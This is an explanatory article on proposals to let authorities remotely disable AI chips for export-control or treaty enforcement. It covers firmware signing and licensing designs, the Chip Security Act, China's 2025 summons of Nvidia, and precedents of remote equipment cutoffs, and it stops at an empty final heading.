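# Remote shutdown of AI chips as a weapon of war, and designs that prevent it

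## AI chips, their makers and the ways to switch them off

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built for training and running AI models. Some proposals for enforcing export controls or AI treaties would let an authority disable these chips after they are sold, to stop the use of chips that are smuggled or serve a forbidden purpose. The same power would work equally well on legally acquired chips, so in a crisis or war, the government of the chip maker's country could use it to cripple a rival's computing. A rival that expects this may refuse to buy the chips or sign such a treaty.

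Every version of the problem involves two states. The supplier state has legal power over the company that designs or makes the chip. The owner state is where the chip runs, and its government could lose the chip in a shutdown. The United States is the supplier state for most of the world's AI chips.

### What the chips do and why it takes so many

Training an AI model consists mostly of multiplying and adding large tables of numbers. An ordinary processor does a few of these multiplications and additions at a time, while an AI chip, or accelerator, does many thousands at once and keeps the numbers in stacks of fast memory next to the computing part. Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022 and is still the industry's unit for measuring computing power, performs roughly 10^15 (a million billion) operations a second.

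Even so, a single chip is far too slow to train the largest models. A US executive order of 2023, since revoked, required developers to report any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. One H100 at top speed would need 10^11 seconds, or a little over 3,000 years, to perform that many. A hundred thousand of them would finish in about a month, if each averaged 40 percent of its top speed because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from one another. Leading developers work at roughly that scale. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, give more than 100,000 H100s as an example of what they use. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, give a figure of tens of thousands of chips, but Nvidia's newer B300 does the work of about three and a half H100s, so the two figures are not far apart.

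An authority concerned only with the most powerful models can therefore ignore a university lab with fifty chips, and even a smuggler with a few hundred. It must be able to shut down tens of thousands of chips at once, but a switch that can do that is also worth using in a war.

### Who can make them

The four leading US designers of AI chips, Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon, all depend on the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. It makes the computing part of their chips and packages it with memory from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States (Epoch AI, *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer*, 2026). TSMC depends in turn on the Dutch company ASML, the only builder of machines that print circuit patterns with extreme ultraviolet light (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, 2024).

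TSMC's share of all contract chipmaking, including simple chips, reached a record 72.5 percent in the second quarter of 2026 (Focus Taiwan, *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2*, 2026). Samsung and China's SMIC came next with 5.9 and 5.4 percent (蘇, *台積越吃越多！全球晶圓代工產值創新高 市占72.5%稱王*, 2026). Fewer companies compete in the advanced processes that AI chips need, and TSMC has the vast majority of the world's capacity for them (Epoch AI, *AI Chip Components*).

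China is the only rival with its own AI chip industry. Huawei designs the chips and SMIC makes them without the ASML machines, which export controls keep out of the country. Somala and Bye estimate that Huawei will produce 1.5 million chips in 2026, compared with about 6 million from Nvidia, and that Huawei's best chip is about seven times slower than Nvidia's B300. By these estimates, Huawei's 2026 chips will have roughly 1/25 of the total computing power of Nvidia's. Somala and Bye expect Huawei to stay around four years behind until 2030.

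How much a state could lose in a shutdown depends on whose chips it runs. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the world's AI computing power equals about 20 million H100s. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that five American companies owned over 70 percent of the total at the end of 2025, and Chinese companies just over 5 percent. These ownership figures exclude smuggled chips. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, count by destination country instead and find that 72 percent have gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10 percent to China.

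That leaves something like 18 percent for everybody else, and these other countries may have the most to fear. China is already replacing American chips. Domestic ones have passed half of its market, although Nvidia still dominates frontier training (Li, 2026, *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*). A country in Europe or the Gulf has no domestic chipmaker like Huawei. If its American chips were shut down, it would have to buy replacements, mostly from companies under the same supplier state, and wait for them. In May 2026 Epoch AI described all three makers of the fast memory as effectively sold out and expected the shortage to last through 2027.

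New chips also soon make up most of the world's AI computing power. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (You) reports that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If sales keep growing at that pace, about three fifths of all the computing power ever sold will be less than a year old, and over four fifths less than two. A switch built into every new chip would thus reach most of the world's AI computing within two years of the first shipment. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) repeats a slower estimate from 2024 of eighteen months to four years for development, then four more years until enough chips carry the mechanism. Under either estimate, older chips would keep running without the switch, and a determined violator would hoard them.

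### Firmware, signatures and secure boot

Each time a chip powers up, its firmware, a small body of low-level software, sets the clocks and voltages and starts the memory. It then manages the chip while it works. Anyone who controls the firmware can control the chip, so chip makers use digital signatures to ensure that only their own firmware will run.

A signature scheme uses a pair of keys, which are simply numbers. The private key makes signatures, and its holder keeps it secret. The public key checks them, and anybody may have it. Suppose an authority sends a chip this message:

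> Chip 4471 may run until 30 June.

A standard formula reduces the message to a short number, its digest. Suppose the digest is 5. The authority's private key is 7, used with the number 33. The authority raises 5 to the 7th power, which gives 78,125, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder, 14. That remainder is the signature, and it travels with the message. The chip holds the public key, 3, and the same 33. It raises 14 to the 3rd power, which gives 2,744, divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 5. The digest of the message it received is also 5, so the signature is valid. If someone changes June to July in transit, the digest changes too, perhaps to 8, and the check fails.

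With numbers this small, anyone could work out the 7 from the 3 and the 33. Real keys of this type are hundreds of digits long, and no publicly known method can work out the private key from the public one in a useful amount of time. A thief who opens the chip and reads out the public key gains nothing, since that key can only check signatures.

Secure boot applies this check at start-up. Nvidia fuses the keys that anchor the process into the H100 at manufacture, as Ansari describes, and the chip refuses to run firmware whose signature is wrong or missing. This protects the owner against criminals and spies who try to install their own software. It doesn't protect the owner against the holder of the private key, because a valid signature shows only who signed the firmware, not whether it is good for the owner. An owner who distrusts the maker's firmware also cannot write a replacement that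 the chip will accept.

Rollback protection stops an attacker from installing old firmware to exploit a flaw that a later release fixed. Signature checks alone do not prevent this, because the old firmware's signature is still valid. The chip therefore stores a minimum version number that can only increase, and rejects any firmware below it. But if a hostile update raises that minimum, the owner cannot reinstall the earlier version that worked.

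Nvidia's recent data center chips have firmware verification and rollback protection, but these probably would not hold against an adversary with physical access to the chip, according to *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. That weakness hurts enforcement more than sabotage, because a smuggler or a treaty-breaking government has months to work on its chips, while the victim of a surprise shutdown has no reason to tamper with them until it is too late.

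### One switch, two uses

Export controls act mainly at the point of sale, and authorities have little information about the chips after that. CNAS describes a smuggler who set up a shell company in Malaysia, ordered 2,400 AI chips from a reseller, installed them in a local data center to fool inspectors and then shipped them to China. Registering such a company costs a few thousand dollars and takes at most a few days, but investigators can take years to expose it. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports trade data suggesting that $3 billion worth of chips went to China through Malaysia, and Epoch AI cites a highly uncertain estimate that more than 100,000 Nvidia chips were smuggled into China in 2024.

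O'Gara and colleagues suggest that if chips' locations could be verified, a regulator could deactivate the ones that turn up in a country under export controls, and companies could keep selling to the countries in between. Remote shutdown could also help enforce an AI treaty, by stopping a state's chips if it broke a promise to keep its training runs below some limit.

Sastry and colleagues argue that computing power is attractive to regulate partly because it is "excludable". A chip is a physical object, so whoever has it can generally keep others from using it, whereas anyone can copy an algorithm. Remote shutdown reverses this by letting someone who does not have the chip stop its holder from using it.

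The authority wants a violator's chips to stop and everyone else's to keep running. Engineers can build a chip that stops when a certain signed message arrives, or when one fails to arrive, but nothing inside the chip connects that message to the owner's conduct. That connection depends on the judgment of whoever holds the private key. Ansari calls the main objection to remote disablement political rather than technical, because the power to disable would become "a single point of geopolitical leverage" that many states would not accept. China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over such suspicions in 2025.

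There are four routes to a dead chip:

- A stop command is a message that makes a working chip cease to work.
- A hostile update is new firmware, properly signed, that disables or cripples the chip once the owner has installed it.
- A hidden trigger is an undisclosed function in the chip or its firmware that disables or corrupts it on a signal or at a set time.
- Refusal to renew applies to chips that need a license, a signed file good for a limited amount of use: the authority issues no new ones and lets the old ones run out.

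Some ways of disabling AI chips remotely are closer to being usable than others. Ansari rates purpose-built off-switches as technically plausible but still without a working prototype, and refusing to renew a license would need chips designed to demand one. A hostile update needs only the signed firmware that chips like the H100 already use, plus an owner willing to install it. Some power to disable chips therefore exists before anyone builds a switch for the purpose, and a fair assessment of any new design has to compare it with that existing power.

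The two tests for every design are whether it can still stop a violator and whether anyone, including the supplier state, can use it against a state that has complied.

A design can easily pass either test alone. A chip with no off switch, no updates and no secrets is useless for both attack and enforcement. A chip that one government can disable on command would work well against violators, assuming they had not tampered with it, but equally well against anyone else. The designs worth debating fall between these extremes and pass each test only to a degree. That degree depends on how many days pass between the decision to disable the chips and the shutdown, what share of them shut down, how many parties must agree, and what the owner can do in the meantime.

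The first test also depends on who the violator is. Ansari distinguishes commercial actors, well-funded groups outside government, and nation states. Ansari argues that no one can promise hardware that fully resists tampering, so the realistic aim against nation states is hardware that shows evidence of it, on the model of nuclear inspections. A license that stops a smuggler with 2,400 chips and no laboratory may only delay a government that has both the chips and the engineers. In the second test, the party at risk is always a state, and the test is what that state would lose on the worst day of a crisis if the supplier used every power the design gives it.

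## The dispute over kill switches in exported AI chips

### China's summons of Nvidia

On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia over "vulnerabilities and backdoors" in the H20. A backdoor is a hidden way to bypass a device's normal protections. The H20 is a weakened AI chip that Nvidia designed to satisfy US export rules for China. The US government had blocked its sale in April and lifted the block about two weeks before the summons, as Tang reported in *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang hauled before China’s cyber cops* (2025).

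Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025) gives the regulator's statement in English. The regulator alleged that Nvidia's chips had serious security problems and noted that US lawmakers wanted tracking features in exported chips. It claimed that American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's "tracking and location" and "remote shutdown" technologies were already mature, but it named none of these experts and cited no document or test. It ordered Nvidia to explain the risks and hand over supporting material, which left the company to prove that no backdoor existed.

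*China's cyberspace body summons Nvidia for H20 chip security risks* (2025), published that afternoon by the state news agency Xinhua, repeated the claim about remote shutdown but added no evidence. Ten days earlier, the Ministry of State Security had warned more broadly on WeChat that foreign manufacturers might build backdoors into chips and control devices through special signals. The ministry's examples concerned spying, such as switching on a microphone, and it suggested that people in sensitive posts use Chinese chips. Beijing was trying to build up its own chip industry at the time, so it had a commercial as well as a security reason to spread the allegation.

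Two public statements from before the summons come fairly close to the claim attributed to American experts. Rep. Bill Foster, a physicist and Democrat from Illinois, said in May 2025 that the technical tools existed to keep powerful AI out of the wrong hands. In *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), CNAS found that chips from Nvidia and three other American firms already had many of the features needed for remote enforcement, but thought those features needed much more work to be secure enough. Neither statement supports the word "mature". A stronger reason to fear remote shutdown is that a hostile update could disable a chip that has no special kill switch.

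A summons is not a penalty under Chinese law, and Geopolitechs estimates that the largest likely fine for a company is 500,000 yuan, or about $70,000. The greater threat was a formal cybersecurity review. The American memory maker Micron failed one in May 2023, and some Chinese operators of critical infrastructure then had to stop using its products.

By December 2026, Nvidia had told investors to expect no revenue from China, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). It had stopped selling the H200, a stronger chip that Washington still allowed into China case by case, although less advanced chips had brought in $2.4 billion there in the latest quarter. It is impossible to say how much of this decline came from fear of a shutdown, because American export controls and China's preference for domestic chips would also have reduced sales.

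### The American proposals of 2024

The proposals that alarmed Beijing were originally meant to make export controls more targeted. Controls broad enough to catch smuggling through third countries reduce American firms' sales and push customers toward other suppliers. CNAS argued in 2024 that if chips enforced the rules, the United States could restrict particular users and sell more freely to everyone else. It also suggested promising chip companies access to export markets in return for building the security features.

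The CNAS design puts a hardened security module on every high-performance data center chip. The module checks that the chip's firmware is valid and current. If the chip requires an operating license, the module also checks that the license is current. The manufacturer or a regulator renews the license periodically. If either check fails, the module blocks the chip from operating. CNAS stresses that the design doesn't need secret monitoring or insecure back doors.

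An owner state would still have reasons to worry. The module would force users to install new firmware when the maker fixed a flaw. That makes sense against a smuggler who keeps an old version with a known hole, but refusing an update is also the owner's simplest defense against a hostile one. CNAS also sees an advantage in the government being able to require the features now and leave them unused until a new threat appeared, so a buyer would have to trust every American government that might hold office during the chip's working life. CNAS defines an "adversary" as anyone who tries to get around the mechanism, which leaves out an authority that misuses it.

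Castro's *U.S. Policymakers Should Reject “Kill Switches” For AI* describes two mechanisms that RAND, an American research organization, proposed in the same period. Under offline licensing, each license covers a specified amount of computation. With a "fixed set", a chip can exchange data only with chips on a preapproved list, or only below a certain speed. This restriction would let American companies export small clusters while making it hard for anyone to combine them into a supercomputer.

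Castro, who writes for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, illustrates offline licensing with the example of a sale of 10,000 chips to a technology company in India. If the company resold them to a Chinese firm, Nvidia or the US government could refuse further licenses, and the chips would become useless. They could also refuse licenses for chips that never left India. Castro's main objection is that foreign users would fear that the US government could unilaterally shut down their computing, which even close allies would find hard to accept.

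American officials have the same fear about foreign products. Castro notes that the Biden administration worried that China could remotely disable connected cars on American roads and cranes in American ports. This makes it hard for Washington to ask other governments to accept kill switches in American chips.

It is much less clear how many buyers would act on that fear. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another Washington think tank, expects suspicion of American chips to open a market for companies in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Israel. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* cites allies that reconsidered buying the F-35 fighter, partly because of American control over its software. But the alternatives to American AI chips, including Huawei's, are poor. In the next few years, a worried government is more likely to buy American chips and demand guarantees,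 or to stay out of a treaty that relies on them, than to find an equally good chip elsewhere.

The fixed set attracts less of this criticism, and Castro calls it much less controversial. The maker writes the list of permitted partners into the chips before the sale, so there is no later renewal for anyone to refuse. But this design gives up a good deal of enforcement. The smuggler in Malaysia who moved 2,400 chips to China could have moved them as a set, and they would still have worked together.

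### Nvidia's answer and the Clipper Chip

Nvidia told the Associated Press after the summons that its chips have no backdoors for remote access or control. The company's longer statement, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, argues that chips should never have them. It responds to the American proposals as much as to the Chinese allegation. Nvidia argues that kill switches would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors", because whoever gained control of the switch would control all the chips at once.

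Its historical example is the Clipper Chip, which the US government introduced in 1993 with the backing of the National Security Agency. The chip encrypted communications, but the government kept a way to obtain the keys and decrypt them. According to Nvidia, researchers found fundamental flaws, the stored keys created a central weakness, and the mere existence of government access destroyed users' confidence. The government abandoned the program. CSIS adds that European and Asian firms sold rival products by promising privacy, and that American companies lost business.

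Nvidia has a strong case against a secret backdoor. An owner cannot plan for an undisclosed function, and a criminal who discovers it may be able to use it as easily as the government that ordered it. A license scheme differs from a secret backdoor in important ways.

If chips obey a stop command, a hacker who copies the authority's private key can shut down other people's chips. If chips instead need licenses to keep running, the hacker can only issue more licenses, which would keep chips running that the authority wanted to stop. This weakens enforcement but doesn't harm the chips' owners. To stop the chips, an attacker would have to destroy every copy of the key or block new licenses until the old ones expired. The Clipper chip failed in a similar way. Its best-known flaw, which the cryptographer Matt Blaze published in 1994, let users keep the encryption while cutting out the government's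 access.

Nvidia's comparison with the Clipper chip holds up better on trust than its critics acknowledge. *The Chip Security Act*, by the advocacy group CAIS Action Fund, the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, argues that Clipper was a classified program with secret algorithms, while chip tracking would be transparent. But Clipper drove users away because they knew the government could get at its keys. An open license scheme could meet the same reaction, because buyers would know that a foreign government could switch off their chips.

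Nvidia also compares a kill switch to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake. A license scheme is more like a car that needs a new code from the dealer every month. That is better for the driver, who knows the terms and how many days are left, than a brake that may lock on the highway. But the dealer can still disable the car by withholding the next code. This part of Nvidia's argument therefore applies almost fully to a license that one company or government can withhold. It is weaker only if the chip's owner holds a long supply of licenses or can get them from somebody else.

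Nvidia's statement praises "timely patching" with the user's knowledge and consent, but consent is little protection against a hostile update. Nvidia may therefore well have built no kill switch and still hold a key that could sign an update containing one.

### What the Chip Security Act would require

The American bill that the Chinese regulator had in mind is about finding smuggled chips. Foster and Rep. Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and Sen. Tom Cotton introduced it in the Senate. The original text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025), states that better detection could allow looser export controls and larger shipments to more partners.

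A later version of the plan, dated 28 June 2026, appears in Huizenga's (2026) *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*. It would give the Secretary of Commerce 210 days after the Act became law to report to Congress on possible methods, 270 days to propose regulations and a year to make them final. From then on, every covered chip exported or transferred abroad would need a "chip security mechanism" that reliably shows whether the chip has been diverted to a forbidden destination.

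A chip security mechanism could be a periodic visit by an auditor who counts the chips, a declaration by a trusted company that all of them are accounted for, or a location check over the network. The Secretary could demand different mechanisms from different regions and companies, and could waive the rules altogether if they burdened American competitiveness too much. The Act would not apply to chips inside the United States, or to chips neither designed nor marketed for AI data centers.

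Nothing in the Act "may be construed to direct the Secretary" to require a mechanism that could hinder a chip's capability or functionality, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". Geofencing would make a chip stop working outside a permitted area.

Read literally, the June text means only that the Act does not order the Secretary to require a kill switch, though supporters describe it as a ban. CAIS Action Fund writes that the Act "explicitly forbids" kill switches, and the lobbying group FDD Action (2026) told lawmakers that the clause ensures the mechanisms will not affect how chips function. A neighboring clause says that the Act does not direct the Secretary to limit Commerce's other enforcement powers either. CNAS had suggested in 2024 that early operating licenses could arrive as a firmware update tied to the terms of an export license, and nothing in the June text clearly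 rules that out. A government that wanted to reassure foreign buyers would prohibit any American authority from requiring or using a means of disabling exported chips, though a later Congress could repeal that prohibition.

An earlier version of the Chip Security Act gave Beijing more to cite. It directed the government to study further mechanisms that would change a chip's functionality, by degrading its performance or with a kill switch, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities*. The June text still requires regular studies of better mechanisms. These studies may cover any method the Secretary thinks appropriate for preventing "unauthorized use", and a license that expires would qualify.

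The deadlines have also slipped. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, the blogger Rehman (2026) compared the 2025 bill with the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. The first requirements would now take effect after a year instead of 180 days. The enhanced mechanisms might not become compulsory until about four years after enactment, and the new version says that the Secretary "may" impose them, while the earlier bill said "shall". Rehman, who wants faster action, also points out that periodic inspections give smugglers time to move chips before the auditors arrive.

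The committee voted 42–0 in March to advance the Chip Security Act (The Ripon Advance, *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act*). Congressional leaders then worked to attach the Act and two other measures restricting China's access to chips and chipmaking machines to the annual defense bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Beijing denounced the move in July as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

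By November the measures were in the Senate's package for the defense bill, and a supporter told Reuters that the White House was the remaining hurdle. The same report, The Straits Times' *Nvidia spy allegations likely to spur laws to tighten China’s access* (2026), quotes a former congressional staff member who considered Nvidia the Act's biggest opponent. Sen. Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, approved the measures on 3 December. Faisal calls him the last lawmaker whose approval they needed. A few days later, in IANS's *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (2026), Sen. Jim Banks described export-control legislation from several senators, including Cotton, as "baked into" the bill.

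House Republicans had published the text of a bill by 9 December, but Congress had not yet passed it. RIA Novosti's *В США ужесточат ограничения на экспорт чипов в Китай* (2026) reports that the bill would limit shipments of certain chips to China to half of what American customers receive and bar the most advanced chips from being sent there. The report does not mention tracking, so it does not show which version of the Chip Security Act's wording survived.

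### Tracking a chip and stopping it

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the Act in March 2026, calling its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives reacted in technical discussions with "yeah, of course we can do this". Foster has nothing from Nvidia in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) summarizes the interview.

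Nvidia's conduct partly supports Foster. In December 2025 it announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor their chips across data centers and could indicate which country the chips are in. A year later it said it would require foreign "neoclouds", companies that rent out AI chips, to use the tool so that US government auditors could track the processors. Nvidia can therefore hardly consider all tracking infeasible, though identifying which country a cooperative customer's chip is in is easier than catching a smuggler.

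For the location check in the Act, a server at a known place sends the chip a request, the chip returns a signed reply, and the server measures how long the exchange took. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometers in a thousandth of a second. Since the signal must go both ways, a chip whose reply arrives within that time is at most 150 kilometers away. A server in Singapore might receive a reply from a chip in southern Malaysia within a few thousandths of a second, but a reply from Shanghai, some 3,800 kilometers away, would take at least 25 thousandths.

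CSIS reports critics' fears that states could fool the location check with proxies or artificial delays. Delay only makes a chip look farther away, so it cannot make a chip in Shanghai appear to be in Malaysia. A stolen signing key could do so by letting a computer near the server answer in the chip's place. CSIS rightly criticizes the draft it examined for not saying what happens if someone breaks the protected part of the chip. The cost looks small, at least. CSIS gives estimates of under $1 million for the firmware and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for 100 to 500 servers.

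CAIS Action Fund's main reply to Nvidia is that if a chip failed this check or was moved to another country, it would keep running at full speed. That is correct, but it also limits tracking as a means of enforcement. A failed check can start an investigation or end future sales, but a government that has already smuggled in the chips it needs can ignore both.

CAIS Action Fund quotes Nvidia as conceding that "software features, controlled by the user, are not hardware backdoors", but the quotation omits the first word of Nvidia's sentence, "optional". A check required by law is not optional, so Nvidia's sentence does not cover it. The June text would also let Commerce keep a record of each exported chip's location and current user. The record could not be used to shut chips down, but a government that had another way to do so could use it to identify exactly which chips belonged to its rival.

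In the same interview, Foster announced plans for a stricter bill in the new year, under which advanced chips would need a license to operate and would have to verify it before they could connect. Supporters defend Foster's tracking bill as free of kill switches, but foreign buyers will judge it with the planned licensing bill in mind.

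## Whether a supplier's government would use a shutdown in war

Foreign buyers who distrust an off switch are guessing at what the supplier's government would do with it in a crisis. No government is publicly known to have remotely disabled another state's AI chips, so the evidence must come from other equipment. Some suppliers have cut off their customers, others could but have not, and in several well-known cases suppliers are only suspected of being able to.

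### Cutoffs that happened

In spring 2022 Russian troops took 27 farm machines, worth almost $5 million, from a John Deere dealership in the occupied Ukrainian city of Melitopol. They hauled some of the machines 700 miles to Chechnya, but the machines would not start. The dealer, Agrotek, had locked them remotely, according to *Farm Equipment*, and GPS showed where they had gone. CNN's *Russians plunder $5M farm vehicles from Ukraine* is based on one Ukrainian businessman's account. DW's *How farm vehicles stolen by Russia were remotely disabled* (2022) adds some support, because the Swedish manufacturer Väderstad also reported a remote lock on stolen machines.

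The lock was still working when these reports appeared, though some experts thought the thieves could hack the software. The thieves could also sell the parts. The dealer was acting against theft and no government took part, so the closest equivalent for AI chips is shutting down a smuggled shipment, which is enforcement rather than sabotage.

Microsoft's treatment of Nayara Energy in July 2025 is closer to what an owner state fears. The Russian oil company Rosneft owns 49 percent of Nayara, which runs India's third-biggest refinery. The European Union imposed sanctions on Nayara on 18 July, and Microsoft stopped serving the company within ten days. Employees lost access to their email and company data, although Nayara said it held "fully paid-up licences", according to The Week's *Microsoft suspends services to Nayara co sues firm in Delhi High Court* (2025). Nayara turned to the Indian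 provider Rediff for email and sued Microsoft in Delhi. Microsoft restored everything two days after the court issued notice, before the hearing, according to WorldECR (2025).

It is unclear how much harm this did. Nayara told the court that it needed the data for daily operations, but Rediff's *Microsoft Restores Services To Nayara* (2025) quotes it as later reporting "no disruption to business continuity". The refinery cut back its operations, but Hydrocarbon Processing's *Microsoft restores services to Russia-backed Nayara Energy* (2025) attributes this to a lack of fuel storage and to shipowners who wanted to end their contracts. For a buyer of AI chips, it is more worrying that an American company cut off an Indian customer because of European law. Any government with enough power over the supplier's business can cause a cutoff, even if it has no quarrel with the owner state.

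The nearest precedent for refusal to renew comes from solar power. An inverter converts the current from solar panels into the kind that homes and the grid use. In November 2024, some inverters from the Chinese company Deye stopped working in the United States and displayed a message telling owners to contact their dealer. heise online's *Photovoltaics* quotes Deye as saying that the devices regularly check their own authorization and had displayed the message "without human interaction". Deye said the check was meant to stop the use of inverters that lack American safety certification, and denied controlling any device remotely.

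BornCity's *Deye deactivates solar inverters in USA, UK and Pakistan* gives a commercial explanation for the shutdown instead. The American company Sol-Ark had the exclusive right to sell Deye's inverters in the United States, but other firms had sold them there too. Sol-Ark said it had no control over Deye's actions, but offered the affected households a possible solution. Neither company admitted to stopping the inverters. A government that let AI chip licenses lapse could similarly deny responsibility by blaming an automatic check.

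In March 2025 the US government withheld support from Ukraine, a partner at war, to change its policy. *Trump pauses U.S. military aid to Ukraine* (Madhani, Miller and Mascaro, 2025) reports that President Trump paused military aid a few days after arguing with President Zelenskyy at the White House. The government also stopped sharing intelligence. The pause did not disable weapons that Ukraine already had, but *Europe Urged to Reconsider F-35 Purchase from US Over ‘Kill Switch’ Fears* (SOFX, 2025) mentions reports that Ukraine's HIMARS rocket launchers may have lost American targeting data. The US lifted both measures on 11 March, about a week after imposing them, when Ukraine signaled that it was open to a 30-day ceasefire. Lee (2025) describes the suspension as an apparent effort to push Zelenskyy into talks.

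Enemies also disable each other's equipment in wartime. About an hour before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, hackers wiped tens of thousands of modems on a satellite network belonging to the American company Viasat. Western governments later attributed the attack to Russia. In September 2024 Israel blew up thousands of pagers that it had secretly sold to Hezbollah. These attacks leave little doubt that a state at war would disable its enemy's equipment remotely if it could. But Russia had broken into an American company's network, and Israel had sold the pagers through front companies, so neither state had to sacrifice the reputation of one of its own major exporters. The United States would have to sacrifice Nvidia's if it shut down the company's chips.

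### Capabilities confirmed but not used

In 2025 Ruter, the public transport operator for the Oslo region, tested two electric buses inside a mountain to isolate them from outside signals. Ruter's *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses* reports that the Chinese maker Yutong could reach its bus's battery and power controls over the mobile network, through a Romanian SIM card, to install updates and diagnose faults. In theory, Yutong could therefore stop the bus. The other bus, from the Dutch maker VDL, could not receive software updates over the air.

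Ruter has no evidence that Yutong misused this access, according to ScandAsia's *Norway reviews cybersecurity after hidden remote-access feature found in Chinese buses*. The operator also found the problem fairly easy to fix, because the bus had only one link to the outside. Ruter could cut that link, or delay incoming signals long enough to inspect an update before the bus received it.

People other than the maker can also misuse remote access. pv magazine's *AI-enabled hacks expose remote shutdown risk in microinverters* (2026) reports that the security firm Jakkaru found a flaw in small inverters from the Chinese company AP Systems that could have let a hacker shut down tens of thousands of them at once. AP Systems fixed the flaw after Jakkaru warned it.

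After the United States paused aid to Ukraine, European newspapers asked whether it could ground the F-35 fighters it had sold to allies. The Pentagon's F-35 office replied, "There is no kill switch" (Fortune, 2025), and the Belgian and Swiss militaries agreed. TWZ's *You Don’t Need A Kill Switch To Hobble Exported F-35s* agrees that there is no evidence of a switch, but argues that the United States could get nearly the same result by ending its support for the jets.

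Owners of the F-35 must send many sealed electronic parts back to approved workshops for repair. Before each mission they load files describing enemy air defenses, and these files depend on work at American facilities. Britain asked for its own laboratory to reprogram the jets, and the United States refused in 2009. Without American support, a fleet would quickly lose much of its value in combat and then run short of parts. In 2019 the United States removed Turkey from the program for buying Russian air-defense missiles and blocked the delivery of jets that Turkey had paid for.

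### Capabilities only suspected

In May 2025 Reuters reported that American experts had taken apart Chinese-made inverters and found communication devices that the product documents did not mention. Such a device could let someone bypass utilities' firewalls and switch off inverters remotely. Reuters relied on two unnamed people, who would not name the manufacturers or say how many devices the experts had found. The US energy department said that undocumented functions might not have "malicious intent". The devices could be cheap standard parts that the manufacturers did not list.

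But the possible damage is large. A European industry group estimates that inverters made in China control more than 200 gigawatts of Europe's solar capacity, and experts told Reuters that control of 3 or 4 gigawatts could cause widespread disruption.

American reactions to the inverter story resemble China's reaction to the H20. *Major Concerns About Microelectronics* (Annett, Hanson and Giordano, 2025) treats the devices as a proven discovery, calls them "a latent kill switch", and argues that the United States should make all the electronics for its military AI systems at home or in closely allied countries. In July 2026 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) blocked new foreign-made inverters on security grounds, according to *FCC blocks new foreign-made power inverters and advanced robots* (Miller, 2026). Like the Chinese regulator, it acted on a suspicion without publishing proof.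 The measure covered a whole category of foreign products rather than particular distrusted companies, a shift that *The FCC Covered List* (Badgi, 2026) identifies across the agency's recent decisions. *FCC Narrows Covered List Restrictions on Foreign Power Inverters* (Casper, 2026) reports that the agency narrowed the restriction less than a month later.

There is better evidence for the reported off switch in ASML's chipmaking machines, but nobody has confirmed it on the record. A May 2024 Bloomberg article, republished by TechCentral, reported that the Dutch government had asked ASML what would happen to the machines in Taiwan if China invaded. Two unnamed people told Bloomberg that ASML replied it could disable them remotely. ASML, TSMC and the Dutch trade ministry declined to comment. Even if there is no off switch, the machines need so much upkeep that they would soon stop without ASML's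 spare parts.

In this case the owner probably wants the switch to exist. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, had already warned publicly that an invasion would leave its factories "non-operable". In 2014, after the insurgent group ISIS captured American tanks and helicopters from the Iraqi army, Scientific American's *The Case for Kill Switches in Military Weaponry* proposed weapons that expire unless they receive a coded renewal signal. AI chips that need licenses could protect an ally in the same way, since an invader who seized a data center could not renew the licenses. But until then, the ally would have to trust the supplier to keep renewing them.

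### What carries over to AI chips

Today's AI chips depend less on their supplier than the F-35 does. An H100 that gets no updates keeps computing, though its owner loses security fixes and, eventually, the ability to replace broken parts. This decline is much slower than that of an F-35 without support. A license requirement would remove most of this advantage. Scientific American described a renewal signal controlled by the supplier as turning weaponry into "a service rather than a product", but conceded that many buyers would go elsewhere.

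Ruter's remedy works only partly for AI chips. A data center's owner can block most remote commands by isolating the chips from the internet and inspecting or refusing updates. These measures don't protect a chip that stops working when it fails to receive a license.

Nayara's recovery is an even poorer guide. It found another email provider within days, and Microsoft presumably cared about its business in India and about Indian courts. A state that lost tens of thousands of AI chips could not rent or buy that many elsewhere in a week, especially while the makers of their memory are sold out. No court in the owner state could make the supplier state reverse a shutdown it had ordered during a war.

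### What a rival would lose

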